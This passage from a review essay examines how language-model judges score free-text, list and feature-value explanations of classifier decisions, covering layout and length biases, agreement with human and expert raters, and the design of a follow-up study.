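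They also leave open whether free text would score higher on accuracy to the image if the judge could see the photographs that the text mentions. The first judge may have penalised free text for true comparisons with photographs it could not see. The second judge saw those photographs, so its scores for each format would answer this. The two judges' overall averages differed by only 0.03 points, but those averages combine all the formats.

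Even if two language models agreed completely, they could share a bias that people do not have, such as one toward tidy lists.

### A judge that knows the format

The judge could hardly have scored Instruction Following without the format description that came with each explanation, but that description may also have changed the judge's standards for other qualities.

Instruction Following scores averaged 4.70 for free text, 4.82 for feature lists and 4.43 for feature-value pairs. These scores measure how well the models filled in a template, and the feature-value template was the most demanding of the three, so its lower score should not count as evidence that feature-value pairs make worse explanations.

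The rubric gives a 5 only for following every instruction. A model that follows instructions equally reliably in every format therefore has more chances to lose a point when the format has more instructions. It also has more chances to make a false claim when the explanation is longer.

The judges were also inconsistent about this quality. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues blame the axioms, and write that agreement between the second judge's two runs recovers considerably without them. But in their own figures, agreement on Instruction Following falls slightly when the axioms are removed, from 0.34 to 0.30, so the inconsistency affects the three main formats too.

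An overall score that included Instruction Following would penalise feature-value pairs twice, once for breaking the template and again for any damage that did to the content. Compliance matters when a program needs to read the rules, but a missing tag is usually harmless to a human reader.

### A liking for layout

A judge can also respond to how an explanation looks. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this with pairs of answers that had the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. Five models chose the better answer or declared a tie. The bias score is the share of choices for markdown minus the share for prose, so an unbiased judge should score 0.

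| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On a subset of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, close to the average of 57% for two human annotators. The human average has a standard error of roughly 9 percentage points, so it is compatible with no preference. It is clearly below the rates of the most biased judges, but not clearly below the 73% of the least biased of the four.

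These were pairwise choices between chat answers. When two answers have the same content and differ only in layout, a slight preference for one layout can decide nearly every pair. The judge in the central experiment scored one explanation at a time against a rubric, so layout probably affected its scores less. It also reasoned before scoring, and Soumik found that making judges reason step by step reduced the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

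The scores in the central experiment do not suggest a general preference for lists either. Such a preference should have raised the scores of feature lists on every quality, but they only tied with free text on completeness and scored slightly lower on discriminativeness. It is more plausible that the format of feature-value pairs raised their scores on specificity, where they had their largest lead over free text. "Petal colour: white" looks more precise than "the petals are white", although it contains the same information. Rewriting explanations from one of these formats into the other and scoring both versions would show how much of the lead comes from appearance.

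The second column of the table comes from 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no new facts. Three judges preferred the longer answer, and Claude leaned towards the shorter one. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete. The direction of any length bias in a format comparison therefore depends on the judge. A judge biased towards length would favour feature-value replies, and one biased against it would favour short lists. Soumik did not test gpt-5-thinking-mini, so the direction of any length bias it has is unknown.

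### Other comparisons of model judges with people

Two further studies report encouraging agreement between model judges and people, and in both the headline figure is weaker than it looks.

In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of predictions from tables of data, such as whether a customer will leave a telephone company. The model rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities. To check its ratings, they had 48 people rate six explanations of one customer's case. For the four text-only explanations, people's average ratings on each quality (32 averages in all) correlated with the model's at 0.69.

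That correlation mixes differences between explanations with differences between qualities. Across the whole study, GPT-5.4 gave text explanations an average of 5.7 for clarity but only 2.9 for helping someone act. If people also find explanations clearer than they are useful, the correlation will be high even if people and the model disagree about which explanation is better. Within single qualities, the correlations ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.89 for helping someone act, where people and the model ranked the explanations in nearly opposite order. Each of these correlations is based on only four explanations, so even a perfect match could be due to chance.

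Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 rated explanations higher on all eight qualities when a plot accompanied the text. Human participants rated some of the same explanations both with and without a plot, but the researchers do not report whether people shared this preference. The preference need not be a bias, because a plot adds information.

They also found that GPT-5.4's rating for how intuitive an explanation is fell by 1.84 points when the prompt told it to answer as an ordinary user instead of a developer. The choice of judge also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.4's ratings of how understandable an explanation is overall correlated at 0.67 with Claude Opus 4.7's but only at 0.18 with Mistral Small 4's, and the latter two models' ratings did not correlate at all. The near-perfect comprehensibility scores of the three formats in the central experiment thus depend on how one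 model simulates a non-expert.

The study gives another reason not to use a judge to rate how faithful explanations are to the model. GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings were almost uncorrelated (ρ = −0.13) with the results of a removal test.

*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) studied explanations of software bugs. Twelve people with a background in software engineering marked 24 explanations as pass or fail on four criteria, and three model judges did the same. One judge was gpt-5-mini, which is closely related to the judge in the central experiment.

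| Criterion | People passed | Judges passed | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the right problem | 91% | 92% | 86% | 85% |
| Explains the causal chain | 78% | 93% | 74% | 74% |
| Suggests useful next steps | 90% | 96% | 88% | 87% |
| Is brief | 58% | 90% | 58% | 57% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the judges can reliably replace people on the first three criteria but are less reliable on brevity. The last column, which is not in their paper, casts doubt on this by showing the agreement expected by chance. If people pass a share h of the explanations and judges independently pass a share j, they will agree in hj + (1 − h)(1 − j) of cases. The observed agreement is no more than slightly above this level on any criterion. It is high on the first three mainly because of the ceiling problem, since people and judges both passed nearly every explanation.

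The result on brevity is more informative. The judges passed 90% of the explanations and people only 58%, so models seem to pass explanations that readers find too wordy. None of the 24 explanations got the same verdict on brevity from all twelve people. A judge model that repeated the task twelve times gave the same verdict every time on about 69% of them, but this consistency doesn't show that its verdicts were accurate. In the central experiment, the raters were much closer to the judge on conciseness, perhaps because those explanations were only a sentence or a few phrases long.

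### What experts object to

Experts notice faults that general judges and faithfulness tests miss. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They used two automatic methods to pick out the passages that had most influenced the classifier. One legal expert read the selected passages from ten cases, without the rest of the text, and judged whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to establish one.

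The passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases with the first method and in seven with the second, although the second had the best faithfulness scores in the study. The expert mainly complained that the passages were unreadable. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or broke off just before the important fact. For comparison, a second expert had selected passages by hand, choosing whole paragraphs that kept the events in order.

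This warning applies more to fragments than to feature lists. "White petals" makes sense on its own, and a language model that writes a list is unlikely to produce half a date. But the broader lesson does apply to images. Evidence that changes a classifier's output may not persuade a specialist, who may need the connections between facts as well as the facts. Free text can include those connections, while the feature-list prompt in the central experiment ruled them out. Losing them could be serious in law, where the sequence of events matters, but it matters less when identifying a daisy.

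Namazov and colleagues also asked whether model judges could replace the expert. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Three models judged whether the passages were sufficient without being given examples, and the best reached 0.40 and the worst −0.03. With only 30 sets of passages, the plausible range for the best model ran from 0.05 to 0.71. The human judgments came from a single expert, and another lawyer might have set a different standard.

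*Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models* (Pourghasem, 2025) comes closer to comparing formats. At most twelve people, with varying familiarity with AI, read explanations of a model that recognised activities, such as walking or sitting, from motion sensors. Each saw two texts based on the same importance scores, one produced by a fixed template and the other written by a language model. Participants preferred the language model's text in 77.8% of responses, and rated it clearer and more helpful.

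The nine non-experts also rated the language model's text more faithful than the template's, even though the template copied the importance scores by rule and Pourghasem considers it fully faithful to them. The language model had invented things in earlier trials, before changes to the prompt reduced the problem. The non-experts apparently mistook clarity for faithfulness. The three experts showed no such difference, but three people are too few to establish that expertise protects against this mistake. The statistical tests also treated repeated answers from the same person as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

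That study compared stiff prose with fluent prose. Neither it nor the legal study showed experts the same decision explained as free text, as a feature list and as feature-value pairs. A study comparing these formats would ideally have botanists read explanations of flowers, or pathologists read explanations of tissue images, with the content held constant as far as possible.

### Preferring an explanation and deciding well with it

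If such a study found that botanists liked free text best, that would not show that free text helped them check labels. An explanation is useful for checking if it leads people to accept correct labels and reject wrong ones, and a persuasive explanation may lead them to accept wrong labels too.

In an invented 2-way task, a model labels 90% of flowers correctly, and a reader who rejects its label chooses the other class.

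| | Readers accept correct labels | Readers accept wrong labels | Final answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | – | – | 90.0% |
| Persuasive format | 98% | 90% | 89.2% |
| Plainer format | 96% | 50% | 91.4% |

Readers might well prefer the persuasive format, because it makes them feel more confident and they seldom discover their mistakes. Yet they would do slightly better by simply trusting the model, and better still with the plainer format.

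Porbeck and colleagues used language models in place of readers, giving them explanations of bugs and counting how many of their repairs made the failing test pass. In one set of trials with DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate was 89% with the highest-scoring quarter of explanations, 34% with the lowest-scoring quarter and 50% with no explanation. A poor explanation may therefore be worse than none, but the figures don't prove it, because an easy bug probably leads to both a better explanation and a successful repair.

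A study of the three formats could use the same idea with people. Each participant would see a photograph, a label and an explanation in one format, and would accept or reject the label. Half the labels would be wrong, and participants would say which format they preferred only at the end. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in how often people accept wrong labels, from around 50%, the study would need about 390 decisions on wrong labels in each format. It would need more if each person made many of the decisions, because one trusting participant could then account for many of the acceptances.
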